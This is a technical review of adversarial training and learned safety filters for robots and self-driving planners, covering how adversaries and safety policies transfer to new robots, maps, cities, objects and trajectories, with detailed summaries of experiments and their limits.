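An adversary is most likely to work against a new robot if it exploits a weakness that both robots share. This is easier when the attack changes the situation the robot faces, because a car that cuts in too closely is a problem for almost any driver. An attack that exploits the details of one neural network is much less likely to transfer. For example, *Off the Rails* (2026) describes fixed patterns that an attacker adds to every image from a car's camera. When patterns optimised for one of four driving models were tested on the other three, they had almost no effect on models from a different family and only a partial effect on related ones.

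To work on a new map, the adversary also needs inputs that mean the same thing on every map, such as the path distances Lu and colleagues used. Training on many maps probably helps too, since Qin and colleagues trained their adversary on only one small grid.

If the weaknesses differ, an old adversary may still be a useful starting point. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, studied this with a pedestrian who tries to get hit by a car that has a blind spot. In one series of tests, the blind spot shrank from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions of the car, as if the developer were gradually improving it. Another series used nine cars with different blind spots, chosen so that the best adversary for one did badly against another. They also ran two similar series on a grid, one with an improving robot and one with changing walls and goals.

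In all four series, a reused adversary did better at first than an untrained one. The advantage was smallest on the grids with new walls and goals. In three of the four series, continuing to train only the last layer of the reused adversary's network produced a worse adversary than training one from scratch.

It worked better to keep all the earlier adversaries, train a new one alongside them and learn which to rely on in each situation. With the improving car, this method sometimes needed less than a tenth of the training to match an adversary trained from scratch. On the grids with new walls and goals, it took longer than starting from scratch until Corso and Kochenderfer added a learned conversion between the old situations and the new ones. It then needed up to 50% less training than starting from scratch.

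A developer testing a slightly improved robot can therefore expect the latest adversary to remain useful. For a robot with different weaknesses, a varied collection of adversaries is a better starting point than any single one. In the tests with different cars and different grids, larger collections of earlier adversaries tended to give a bigger head start, probably because they were more likely to include one suited to the new task.

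## Do learned safety policies protect robots in new conditions?

A safety policy, like an adversary, can be useful beyond the training run that produced it, because its goal doesn't depend on the robot's task. If a warehouse robot switches from carrying boxes to inspecting shelves, its task policy has to learn the new task, but its safety policy still has to prevent the same falls and collisions.

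New surroundings are harder for a learned safety policy than new tasks. The policy is trained with a particular definition of failure, particular sensors and an assumed limit on disturbances, and a new building can change all three.

### What ties a safety policy to its training

The designer defines failure as a set of states the robot must never enter, such as those in which its torso touches the ground. A policy trained only to prevent falls will not have learned to avoid a fragile vase, so adding a rule usually requires retraining. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) proposes a filter that receives the rule as a sentence, along with the camera image. Like other latent safety filters, it works from a neural network's compressed summary of the image instead of measured positions. It could in principle follow a rule absent from training, but only if the summary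 preserves whatever the rule refers to.

A new map also changes the failure states, because the walls are in different places. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a vehicle on a track and takes the shape of the nearby boundaries as input. On 11 track shapes that the filter was not trained on, the vehicle left the track in every trial without the filter and in none with it. The filter intervened only 0.1 percentage points more often than one built specifically for each track. This is good evidence that a filter can work on new maps if it can observe what has changed.

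The filter also took grip as an input. In the grip tests, it received the true value and prevented every violation, while a version that assumed normal grip did not prevent them all. A real vehicle would have to estimate its grip, and the estimate could be wrong.

### How ISAACS trains a safety policy

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) scores a run by the lowest value of a safety margin g, which is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere. If g is a car's distance to the nearest obstacle and takes the values 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 metres during a run, the run scores 0.1. An ordinary return adds up rewards, so a long stretch of safe driving could make up for a crash.

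The safety value V(s) is the best score that the robot can guarantee from state s:

V(s) = max over u of min over d of min{ g(s), V(s′) }

Here u is the robot's action, d is the disturbance and s′ is the state that follows. If V(s) is zero or more, the robot can stay safe whatever the disturbance does within its limits. If V(s) is negative, the worst disturbance can force a failure. Programs can solve this equation almost exactly on a grid, but the grid becomes impractically large beyond five or six state variables.

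ISAACS approximates the solution with three neural networks: a safety policy, a disturbance policy and a critic, which estimates the safety value. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program draws a starting state and one of several stored disturbance policies, favouring those that have caused the most failures.
2. The safety policy and the disturbance act together, and the program records the margin at each step.
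3. The critic learns from these records. The disturbance policy learns to lower the critic's estimate and the safety policy learns to raise it, with less frequent updates so that the disturbance has time to adapt.
4. At intervals, the stored safety and disturbance policies play against each other, and the program drops the weakest of each.

The critic learns to predict

(1 − γ)g(s′) + γ min{ g(s′), Q }

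where Q is its current estimate of the value after the next pair of actions. The discount factor γ has to be close to 1. Suppose the margin is 0.4 but the critic expects it to fall to −0.1 later. With γ = 0.5 the result is 0.15, so the state wrongly appears safe. With γ = 0.99 it is about −0.095, which correctly signals danger.

### Certified and uncertified filters

Even a well-trained critic makes mistakes, so Hsu and colleagues built a filter that doesn't rely on it. Before each action, the filter makes a rollout check:

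1. It simulates the proposed action for one step, then the safety policy for a further H steps, with no disturbance.
2. It designs a simple controller that steers the robot back towards this path whenever a disturbance pushes it away.
3. It calculates a region containing every state the robot could reach under any permitted disturbance.
4. If the region contains no failure states and the controller stays within the robot's physical limits, the filter allows the action and stores the plan. Otherwise, the robot follows the last plan that passed.

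The team proved that a robot whose starting state passes the check stays safe for at least H + 1 steps. The proof assumes that:

- the robot's equations of motion are correct, apart from disturbances within the stated limits;
- the robot knows its exact state;
- the failure states are specified correctly;
- the calculated region allows for the full error of the linear approximation used to compute it.

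Each successful check renews the guarantee. If every later check fails, the stored plan eventually runs out and the uncertified safety policy takes over. The guarantee is unlimited only if the plan always ends in a state from which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with five state variables (two for position, plus speed, heading and steering angle). Five variables are few enough to compare the result with a grid solution of about 91 million values. The critic wrongly labelled 1.4% of states as safe and 20.4% as unsafe. When the disturbance came from the grid solution, the learned safety policy failed from 10.4% of the states where a perfect controller would have succeeded.

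The team then compared filters on a car whose task policy would have failed without one. The table shows average safe rates over three training runs.

| Filter | When it allows the task policy to act | Safe rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified, H = 50 | No permitted disturbance can cause a failure | 100% |
| Simulated match | The learned disturbance does not cause a failure | 99% |
| Critic | The estimated safety value is positive | 94% |
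| Critic with a tuned threshold | The estimated value is at least 0.05 | 100% |

Only the certified filter has a guarantee. The tuned critic also had a perfect record, but its threshold came from trial and error and might be wrong for another robot. Certification makes the filter more cautious. Nguyen and colleagues, whose own filter is described below, report that the certified filter overrode the task policy five times as often as an ideal filter would.

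The test behind the 100% result was easier than it may seem, because the learned safety policy was already known to survive the grid solution's disturbance from all 395 starting states. That disturbance is also the worst one for a perfect controller, so one tailored to the learned policy might do more damage. The certified filter should withstand such a disturbance, but the others might not.

The certified filter's guarantee doesn't depend on the test resembling training. If a developer moved the obstacles and entered their new positions in the check, the proof would still apply to any plan that passed. However, the safety policy might steer towards the new obstacles. Few plans would then pass, and the robot might never have a safe one to start from. Hsu and colleagues' car drove on the road it had trained on, so their experiment did not test this.

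### Gameplay filters on two four-legged robots

A walking robot has far too many state variables for a grid solution, and accounting for every possible disturbance would make its filter very cautious. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) developed the simulated match into a filter for a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 motors. The robot trained on flat ground against an adversary that could apply a force of up to 50 newtons anywhere on its torso. It failed if any part other than a foot touched the ground.

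While the real robot walks, a computer repeatedly simulates what would happen if the task policy acted next and the safety policy then took over, with the adversary pushing the robot throughout. If the safety policy brings the simulated robot to a low, stable stance within three seconds without a fall, the task policy continues to control the real robot. Otherwise, the safety policy takes control.

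Requiring a stable stance makes the filter more reliable than only requiring that the robot hasn't fallen yet. A robot that is still upright at the end of a short simulation may already be toppling. In simulation, filters without the stable-stance requirement allowed more falls as the match became shorter, while filters with it allowed none at any length tested.

A lost match proves that a permitted push could make the simulated robot fall, but a win proves much less, because a better adversary might have made it fall. Nguyen and colleagues therefore offer no guarantee, and they advise against relying on the filter alone in a system where failure would be catastrophic.

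The filter was tested on a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 while a person tugged the robot by a rope. The robot also had to cross a small area with a 15-degree slope and two foam mounds, which were out-of-distribution because training used only flat ground. The critic filter in the table intervenes when the estimated safety value is too low.

| Test on the S40 | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | Task policy alone |
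| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tugging runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Individual tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Tugs of up to about 55 newtons withstood | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Terrain runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The terrain result is the best evidence here that a learned safety policy can protect a real robot outside its training conditions. But it comes from only ten runs, and a robot with a 25% chance of falling on each run would have about a 6% chance of completing all ten without a fall. With the filter, the robot also took 2.5 times as long to cross the terrain as in its successful runs with the task policy alone. The person couldn't repeat the tugs exactly for each method, so the differences between methods in the tugging tests are approximate.

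On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the gameplay filter prevented a fall in eight of ten tugging runs, including all five in which the force stayed within 50 newtons. Both falls involved forces above 100 newtons. The manufacturer's walking controller did almost as well, preventing a fall in seven of ten runs, including all five within 50 newtons. Because the team trained a separate safety policy for the Go2, using the same training settings and that robot's simulator model, these results are evidence that the method works on a new robot, but not that a policy trained for one robot works on another.

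Nguyen and colleagues looked for weaknesses by training a new adversary against each finished controller, then running 1,000 simulated games for each pairing. The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 84% to 89% of games with random pushes, 35% to 45% of games against adversaries trained against other controllers, and 3% of games against the adversary trained against the filter. The critic filter did much better against the adversary trained against it, keeping the robot safe in 44% of games.

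Nguyen and colleagues argue that the adversary learned stronger attacks because the gameplay filter was robust. This is plausible, because the same adversary cut the critic filter's safe rate to 10%. Even so, the gameplay filter almost always failed against an adversary trained against it, apparently within the 50-newton limit it was trained for. A person pulling a rope is a much weaker opponent, so the good hardware results don't show that the robot can withstand every push within that limit.

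### Learning unsafe behaviour first

ISAACS and the gameplay filter train the safety policy and the adversary together. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023), in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train the adversary first. Also unlike the other two methods, their method, AdvEx-RL, has the adversary control the robot itself and trains it to break the safety rules as often as possible. The safety policy then learns to behave as differently from the adversary as possible, while moving towards states that are less useful to the adversary.

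The difference between the two policies is a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

E[ ln π_safe(a | s) − ln π_adv(a | s) ]

The average is over the states s and actions a that occur under the safety policy. Behaving differently from the adversary isn't always safe. For example, if the adversary steers into the left wall of a corridor, a policy that turns right behaves very differently but hits the right wall. The safety policy therefore also needs the guidance towards safer states.

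At runtime, the adversary's critic estimates how dangerous each proposed action is. If the estimate exceeds a threshold chosen for that environment, the safety policy acts instead.

A theorem states that increasing the divergence reduces the probability of a safety violation, but it doesn't say what the remaining probability is. It assumes that:

- in any safe state next to an unsafe one, an available action has some chance of leading to the unsafe state;
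- the adversary has explored enough to become optimal;
- every state offers at least one action that can lead to a safe state.

The last two assumptions are hard to meet, because a learned adversary is rarely optimal and a car travelling too fast to stop before a wall may have no safe action left.

Rahman and colleagues tested their method, AdvEx-RL, mainly on three simulated navigation tasks, with attacks on the robot's actions. In one of these tasks, they also made the dynamics, such as air resistance and noise, vary ten times as much as in training. AdvEx-RL kept an average safety score above 75% and did better than seven other methods. The score measures how much of the maximum episode length passes before a violation, so a robot that crashed three-quarters of the way through every episode would score 75% without completing any of them safely. The experiment tested changed physics in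 simulation, so it doesn't show how well the method works in new layouts or on real robots.

### Adding a filter to policies that trained without one

Wu and colleagues directly test whether one safety policy can protect different task policies, using a touchdown game in which each robot tries to reach the other's end line first. Their filter follows *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026). It searches for the action closest to the proposed one among those the critic rates as safe, and uses the safety policy only if it finds none.

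Wu and colleagues trained task policies with this filter in place and also added it to four kinds of task policy that had been trained without it. The table shows results before and after adding the filter, averaged over five training runs. In the attack-and-defence version of the game, only one robot tries to reach a line.

| How the task policy trained | Safe rate, touchdown | Win rate, touchdown | Safe rate, attack and defence | Win rate, attack and defence |
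| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Episode ends at a violation | 84% → 88% | 56% → 51% | 70% → 69% | 68% → 46% |
| Penalty for each violation | 76% → 89% | 53% → 54% | 69% → 77% | 51% → 42% |
| Limit on violations (CPO) | 65% → 84% | 38% → 41% | 47% → 71% | 22% → 31% |
| Limit on violations (adaptive penalty) | 69% → 92% | 37% → 45% | 68% → 76% | 63% → 50% |
| With the filter in place | 90% | 77% | 88% | 78% |

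The filter improved safety in seven of the eight comparisons, so its protection carries over to task policies it did not train with. In attack and defence, however, three of the four policies won less often with the filter. They had never learned to work with it, and Wu and colleagues report that such policies repeatedly propose unsafe actions, so the filter constantly intervenes. A developer who adds a filter to an existing robot may therefore need to retrain the task policy.

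Training with the filter also made the robots harder to exploit. Exploitability is the gap between the return a player could guarantee with perfect play and the return it gets against the opponent that hurts it most. Wu and colleagues prove that exploitability is zero when both players have perfect filters, start from safe states, use only safe strategies and play a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and changes no safe one. The proof also requires a rule that assigns blame for each collision to exactly one player.

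A perfect filter leaves all safe strategies available. So if the game is in equilibrium with the filter in place, no player could do better by switching to another safe strategy once the filter is removed.

Robots using the learned filters still broke a safety rule in 8% to 31% of games. In the touchdown game, the strongest opponent in the team's collection had a win rate 11 percentage points above its loss rate against the filter-trained policy, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods. Some opponents in the collection had no filter, so the result extends beyond the theorem's assumption that both sides play safely. But the finished policy did not face a new opponent trained specifically to beat it, and an opponent of that kind exposed the gameplay filter's weakness.

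On a real Go2, the filter-trained robot played ten attacking and ten defending rounds against a person. It stayed safe in eight attacking rounds and nine defending rounds, compared with six and eight for the policy whose training episodes ended at a violation. The CPO policy stayed safe in all ten defending rounds by keeping out of the person's way, but won none. The person used strategies that were new to the robot, on a familiar playing field. Trackers on the robot and the person supplied their positions, so the trials did not test whether the robot could detect an opponent with its own sensors.

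### Training a policy to work without its filter

Safety filters can become too slow when many robots share a space. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, used a central filter that needs every robot's position and proposed action. Its calculation took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty. The team therefore trained a policy to imitate the filter, a process called distillation, and then removed the filter. The filter uses hand-written rules, so the method involves no adversary.

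The filter's rules limit how fast a robot may approach an obstacle or another robot. In the simplest version,

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where h is the distance beyond a required minimum. With α = 3 per second, two robots may close a remaining gap of 0.5 metres at up to 1.5 metres per second, and a gap of 0.1 metres at only 0.3.

A policy that always trains behind such a filter never encounters the near-collisions it will have to handle without one. The program therefore generates artificial states in which robots are about to collide, uses the filter to find the right actions, and trains the policy to copy them. The policy also learns to reach its goal through reinforcement learning, using either IQL, which learns only from the actions the filter allowed, or SAC, which also estimates the value of the policy's own proposed actions.

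Gadipudi and colleagues trained policies with three simulated robots and tested them without the filter, first in the same setting and then with 16 robots. In the 16-robot test, the robots started on a circle and each had to reach the opposite side, so all their paths crossed near the centre. The table shows the share of episodes with at least one collision.

| Training | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
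| --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2% |
| Distillation with IQL (the default) | 0% | 7% |
| Distillation with SAC | 0% | 13% |
| IQL without distillation | 8% | 100% |
| SAC without distillation | 98% | 100% |

Copying the filter's responses to artificial near-collisions clearly helped with larger teams. Collisions rose from none to between 2% and 13% of episodes partly because 16 robots form 120 pairs, while three robots form only three. In random layouts, where fewer paths cross, the default method's collision rate stayed below 1% with 16 robots.

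The team also proves a limit on the probability of colliding with a given obstacle or robot at any one step:

probability ≤ C × E[ν²] / (αρ)²

Here ν is the average amount by which the policy's action breaks the filter's rule over the distillation states, and ρ is the spare distance built into the rule. The coverage constant C limits how much more often any situation can arise in use than in distillation. The proof assumes that C is finite and that the robots start in safe positions and can change velocity instantly.

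The limit is loose, at about 5% per step with a typical ν of 0.05 metres per second, α = 3, ρ = 0.075 metres and C = 1. Over an episode of up to 1,000 steps, the combined limit exceeds 100%, which is too high to be informative, although a policy with roughly this ν collided in only 0.7% of episodes. The limit also doesn't apply to the 16-robot tests, because those robots controlled their acceleration and could not change velocity instantly. The team has a separate result for such robots, but its allowance for the time between control steps can use up most of the spare distance, so they relied on tests instead.

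On real drones, the policies trained with three robots completed 17 of 18 flights without contact, including flights with five drones. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the policies would need further testing with the drones' own sensors for a site without one.

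## Do the gains carry over to new maps, object types and trajectories?

A robot at a new site usually encounters an unfamiliar layout, new objects and new movement all at once. Researchers tend to test these separately, and several of the most informative tests involve no adversary. Those tests show how much performance a policy loses in a new setting. To find out whether adversarial training reduces that loss, researchers have to compare adversarially trained policies with policies trained similarly but without an adversary, on scenarios new to both.

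### New maps

*IndustryNav* compares training on 18 warehouse scenes with training on all 24, to measure how much an unfamiliar layout reduces performance when there is no adversary. It trained policies with DAgger, in which a policy learns to copy an expert (here a route planner that has the whole map), and with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. No policy had practised the 24 test routes, which ran among moving forklifts, robots and workers.

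| Method | Success, trained on 18 other scenes | Success, trained on all 24 scenes | Blocked steps, 18 scenes | Blocked steps, 24 scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAgger | 25.0% | 45.8% | 29.6% | 16.1% |
| PPO | 41.7% | 66.7% | 25.5% | 19.0% |

A blocked step is a forward move that covers less than 95% of the commanded distance, which the team treats as a sign of a collision. In unseen warehouses, the policies reached fewer goals and probably hit more things.

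The percentages come from small counts: 6 and 11 successes out of 24 for DAgger, and 10 and 16 for PPO. The team trained each policy once and did not match the amounts of training. The policies trained on all 24 scenes also had a third more layouts to learn from, so some of their lead may come from variety rather than familiarity with the test scenes. Replacing six of the 18 training scenes with the test scenes, instead of adding them, would have separated these two effects. The gap may also be larger in practice, because the same five experts built all 24 warehouses in one simulator, and a real building could differ more.

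Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model that works with images and text, had no training in these warehouses but reached the goal on 59% of 96 routes across the 24 scenes, with only 4.9% of its forward steps blocked. PPO's 41.7% in unseen scenes comes from a different set of 24 routes, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, broad pretraining looks like a serious alternative to training in more warehouses.

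### Driving in new cities

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested driving planners in cities absent from their training. The planners were developed on nuPlan, which covers three American cities and Singapore. The team converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 scenarios for the nuPlan simulator. These streets have many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's. The scores in the table are out of 100 and combine safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. The familiar-city scores use replayed traffic.

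| Planner | Familiar cities | New cities, replayed traffic | New cities, reactive traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 70.3 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.4 |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.0 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 49.4 |

With replayed traffic, CaRL leads the next-best planner by 24.5 points. It was trained by reinforcement learning without an adversary, so its success doesn't show that adversarial training helps in new cities.

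CaRL's lead also depends heavily on the test. It shrinks to about 7 points when the other vehicles react. Of the 1,182 scenarios, 490 are in one town, Sindelfingen, where CaRL scored 73.5 with replayed traffic and PDM-Closed scored 27.2. Across the other four cities, weighted by number of scenarios, CaRL's lead is only about 9 points.

CaRL was no safer than PDM-Closed. With replayed traffic, both avoided at-fault collisions in 89% of scenarios. CaRL scored higher mainly because it made 83% as much progress along the route as the human driver, while PDM-Closed made 50%. With reactive traffic, CaRL avoided at-fault collisions in 84% of scenarios and PDM-Closed in 90%. An operator who cares most about collisions might prefer PDM-Closed.

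PDM-Closed has no training data to overfit to, yet its score fell by almost half, so much of every planner's drop must come from harder streets rather than overfitting to familiar cities. Recordings of the human drivers scored only about 65 under nuPlan's usual limits, so the team relaxed several of them to allow for some of this difficulty, which raised the human score to about 91.

Canevaro and colleagues suggest that CaRL did well because reinforcement learning made it practise recovering from its own mistakes. They also point out that its reward closely matches the benchmark's score and that it trained with both replayed and reactive traffic. They leave open how much each factor contributed.

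The benchmark's other half disturbs the car's steering and acceleration. In its harder form, the disturbance x changes slowly from one time step to the next:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − θxₖΔt + σ√Δt εₖ

Here εₖ is a random number drawn afresh at each step, σ sets the strength of the disturbance, Δt is the length of a time step, and θ sets how quickly the disturbance decays towards zero. With θ = 2 per second, an error persists for roughly half a second, long enough to push the car off its line. Unlike an adversary's disturbances, this noise does not depend on the planner's weaknesses.

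At the highest noise level with replayed traffic, CaRL lost 7% of its score in the familiar cities and 5% in the new ones, while PlanTF lost 49% and 32%. All five planners lost a smaller share of their score in the new cities, although Canevaro and colleagues describe the noise as compounding the difficulty of a new city. One possible reason is that a planner that already fails many scenarios has fewer successes to lose.

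### Training on the new city's map

Developers often know where a robot will work, so they can train it on a map of that place before it arrives. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with a method called NOMAD. The policy trains on the new city's map, so the result is not zero-shot.

NOMAD begins with a policy that imitates human drivers in one city. From the second city's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density, a program generates starting positions and destinations. Copies of the policy then drive there together. Each vehicle earns 1 for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. As in other self-play, there is no adversary. Training maximises

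J(π) − λ × average of KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where J is the usual return, π₀ is the original imitation policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the vehicles meet. The penalty discourages the new policy π from abandoning actions that human drivers would probably take, which such a simple reward would otherwise allow.

A policy trained to imitate drivers only in Boston reached its destination in 42% of Singapore scenes. NOMAD raised this to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved copy of the policy was tested. Imitating drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenes gave only 55%. NOMAD also made the driving more realistic, as measured by a standard comparison with recorded human behaviour.

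Most of the improvement came from vehicles staying on the road. They left it in 36% of scenes before the extra training and in less than 1% afterwards. This makes sense for a move from Boston to Singapore, where roads are laid out differently and traffic keeps left.

The most useful control repeated the self-play in Boston and then tested the policy in Singapore. The policy did better than plain imitation but levelled off well below NOMAD. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a policy learns through self-play is largely specific to the city where it trained. However, NOMAD may also have benefited from more varied training, because it had 25,600 generated scenarios while the control practised in recorded Boston scenes.

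TerraZero's policy trained on several American cities drove about as realistically in Singapore as one trained there, so scenes recorded in a single city may not be varied enough for a policy to transfer to new cities. The two studies also measured different things, and a car can drive realistically for a few seconds without reaching its destination.

In NOMAD's main tests, the same policy drove all the moving vehicles. Its low collision rate may therefore not hold in mixed traffic, where Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play policies crashed more often.

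### Changing the scene in front of a robot arm

For robot arms, *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* provides a direct test of an adversary. In its method, RALLY, the robot policy is a program written by a language model. The program calls ready-made tools that find objects in camera images and move the arm. A harness is the software through which the language model writes, runs and corrects the program. RALLY adds a second language model that builds new scenes for practice:

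1. The harness runs the current program on the original scenes and on any scenes added earlier.
2. The scene builder reads the program and the records of these runs, looking for a weakness.
3. It builds several altered scenes, such as one with a different camera angle or an object that moves during the task, and selects one in which the program fails.
4. The harness gets two attempts to correct the program. It keeps a new version only if it does better on the new scene and no worse on the earlier ones it is checked against.

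After two further cycles, the scene builder receives the score

(1 − s₀) × max(0, s₁ − s₀)

where s₀ is the program's success rate on the scene before the correction and s₁ is its success rate two cycles later. A scene that goes from 20% to 90% scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A scene that the program never learns to solve scores zero, and so does one it could always solve. The builder is therefore closer to the methods that look for hard but solvable scenarios than to a minimax adversary. Its neural network doesn't change during this process; past scores appear in its instructions.

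The team tested the finished programs on three held-out sets of altered scenes. The alterations included new camera positions, object textures and object positions, and sudden changes during a task. Average success rose by 14 to 20 percentage points with each of four harnesses. A further comparison on 12 tasks started from the same programs and varied how the practice scenes were chosen:

| Choice of extra scenes | Average success |
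| --- | --- |
| No extra scenes | 67.1% |
| Random | 66.8% |
| Learnability | 65.8% |
| Adversary that sees only records of the runs | 69.6% |
| Adversary that also reads the program | 81.8% |

Random variation gave no benefit here, although it worked well in driving simulators. The number of scenes may explain the difference. RALLY corrects each program on at most eight new scenes, and eight random scenes are unlikely to contain the particular change that breaks that program.

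Almost all the gain depends on the adversary being able to read the program. An adversary cannot read a neural network's weights in the same way, so the result may not extend to most of the robot policies in this field. For programs, general advice or a better model can't easily explain the gain. Claude Fable 5.2, a more capable model than the Claude Sonnet 5.5 used in the main tests, was given a list of the kinds of change to prepare for, but no adversary. Its programs averaged 71.1% on 30 tasks, while Sonnet 5.5's programs averaged 82.6% with an adversary.

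The builder's tools covered the same broad kinds of change as the tests, so most of the test scenes were held out but not out-of-distribution. The team also looked at tasks where the builder had happened never to change the camera. With one of the harnesses, success on those tasks under new camera positions still rose by 19.6 points. Success also rose by 27.5 points under image noise and by 20.7 points with hidden or added objects, in each case on tasks where the builder had never made that kind of change. These gains suggest that the corrections were fairly general, although the team sorted the tasks after training and did not deliberately withhold a kind of change.

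### New object types

The adversarial builder leaves the task's goal unchanged. RALLY's results with new objects come from a second version of the builder, which proposes related tasks just beyond the current program's ability. This version is cooperative rather than adversarial because it receives the same score as the harness.

In one set of ten tasks, the robot places a different grocery item in a basket each time. With the ASPIRE harness, a program refined on the first task succeeded in 10.4% of attempts at the other nine. The success rate rose to 37.8% with practice on randomly proposed tasks, and to 68.9% with practice on the cooperative builder's tasks. Nearly half of the larger improvement therefore came from practising more tasks of any kind.

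Some of the test objects may not have been entirely new. The team required each practice task to differ from every test task in its objects, its goal or its steps, so a practice task could apparently use the same target object as a test task if the surrounding items were different. The program also uses a pretrained vision tool that finds objects from a written description, so its ability to recognise new objects came mostly from that tool rather than from practice.

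The team then ran programs refined only in simulation on a real arm, with 20 trials per condition:

| Condition | No builder | With a builder | Builder's role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original task, can into box | 8 | 20 | Adversarial |
| Can hidden from the main camera | 0 | 14 | Adversarial |
| Box moves during the task | 0 | 20 | Adversarial |
| Strawberry into box | 0 | 19 | Cooperative |
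| Can into bowl | 0 | 20 | Cooperative |
| Cup into bowl | 0 | 20 | Cooperative |
| Cup into another cup | 0 | 15 | Cooperative |

The adversary clearly improved how well the robot handled a familiar task under new conditions. The zeros for new objects are less surprising, because there is no reason to expect a program written to put one can in one box to work with a strawberry. A program trained on randomly chosen tasks would have been a fairer comparison on the real arm.

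### Predicting which changes will cause failures

Testing every change on a physical robot is slow, so in *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses by editing photographs. Red teaming means deliberately searching for a system's failures. In their method, RoboART, people, not a learned adversary, choose the changes, and the program predicts which will harm the robot's performance most.

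1. An image generator edits ordinary camera images, for example by turning the light blue or adding a laptop to the table.
2. The robot's neural network converts each edited image into a list of numbers. The program measures how far these numbers are from those for the most similar training images.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the image counts as abnormal.
4. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of abnormal images.

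The robot normally grasped objects in about 65% of attempts, so the team set the threshold to mark about 35% of ordinary images as abnormal. If a change makes 90% of images abnormal, the predicted success rate is 10%.

More than 500 trials on a real arm, covering twelve changes and two policies, tested RoboART's predictions. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. RoboART correctly predicted that a different table height would reduce success far more than a person standing nearby. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%.

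The team then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where one policy was predicted to do worst: blue light, a blue table background and a different table height. Further training on this data made the policy two to seven times as successful in those conditions. It also became two to five times as successful under other colours of light and background, for which the team had collected no new demonstrations.

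The gains did carry over from blue to red and green, but this doesn't show that they carry over to new types of object. The team did not report retesting the policy with the laptop, the candle or the other added objects. The multiples also look large partly because some of the starting rates were low. A fivefold improvement on 10%, for example, is only 50%. No policy received the same amount of extra data from randomly chosen conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the predictions themselves helped.

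A stricter test would keep a whole class of object out of training, such as by training a driving policy with only cars and pedestrians and then testing it among cyclists. No published study of adversarial driving appears to have done this. *Shift & Drift* comes closest. It tests with more cyclists, but its training data already included some. DRAGEN is the nearest equivalent for robot arms, since its grasping test apparently used whole categories of object that were kept out of training.

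### New trajectories

Moving a familiar kind of vehicle along a new path is much easier to arrange. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, created dangerous encounters from ordinary recordings and used them to train two planners that drive from camera images. Their program works as follows:

1. It rebuilds a recorded street scene in 3D, so that it can move individual vehicles.
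2. It chooses a point on the car's recorded path and plans a route that brings another vehicle there at the same moment.
3. It plans a safe response, either swerving or braking.
4. It renders what the car's cameras would have recorded, and the planner learns to imitate the safe response.

The other vehicle aims at the car's recorded path regardless of the planner's weaknesses, so there is no learned adversary. The team tested the planners on NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop benchmark that renders its scenes with different software. One planner, SparseDrive, chooses among 18 stored path shapes. The team added nine evasive shapes and tested this enlarged version before and after training. The table shows collision rates.

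| Planner | Head-on | Stationary obstacle | From the side | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, enlarged but untrained | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive, enlarged and trained | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |
| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, trained | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |

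The additional path shapes alone made SparseDrive slightly worse, so the improvement must come from the training. It is less certain that the dangerous scenes caused it, because the training set also contained 100 ordinary scenes and the team did not train an enlarged SparseDrive on ordinary scenes alone. They also stopped training when closed-loop performance was highest. If they measured this on NeuroNCAP, the only closed-loop test they report, the 28.2% is somewhat optimistic. The 2,000 runs per planner repeat 20 set-ups, so they contain less variety than 2,000 different set-ups would.

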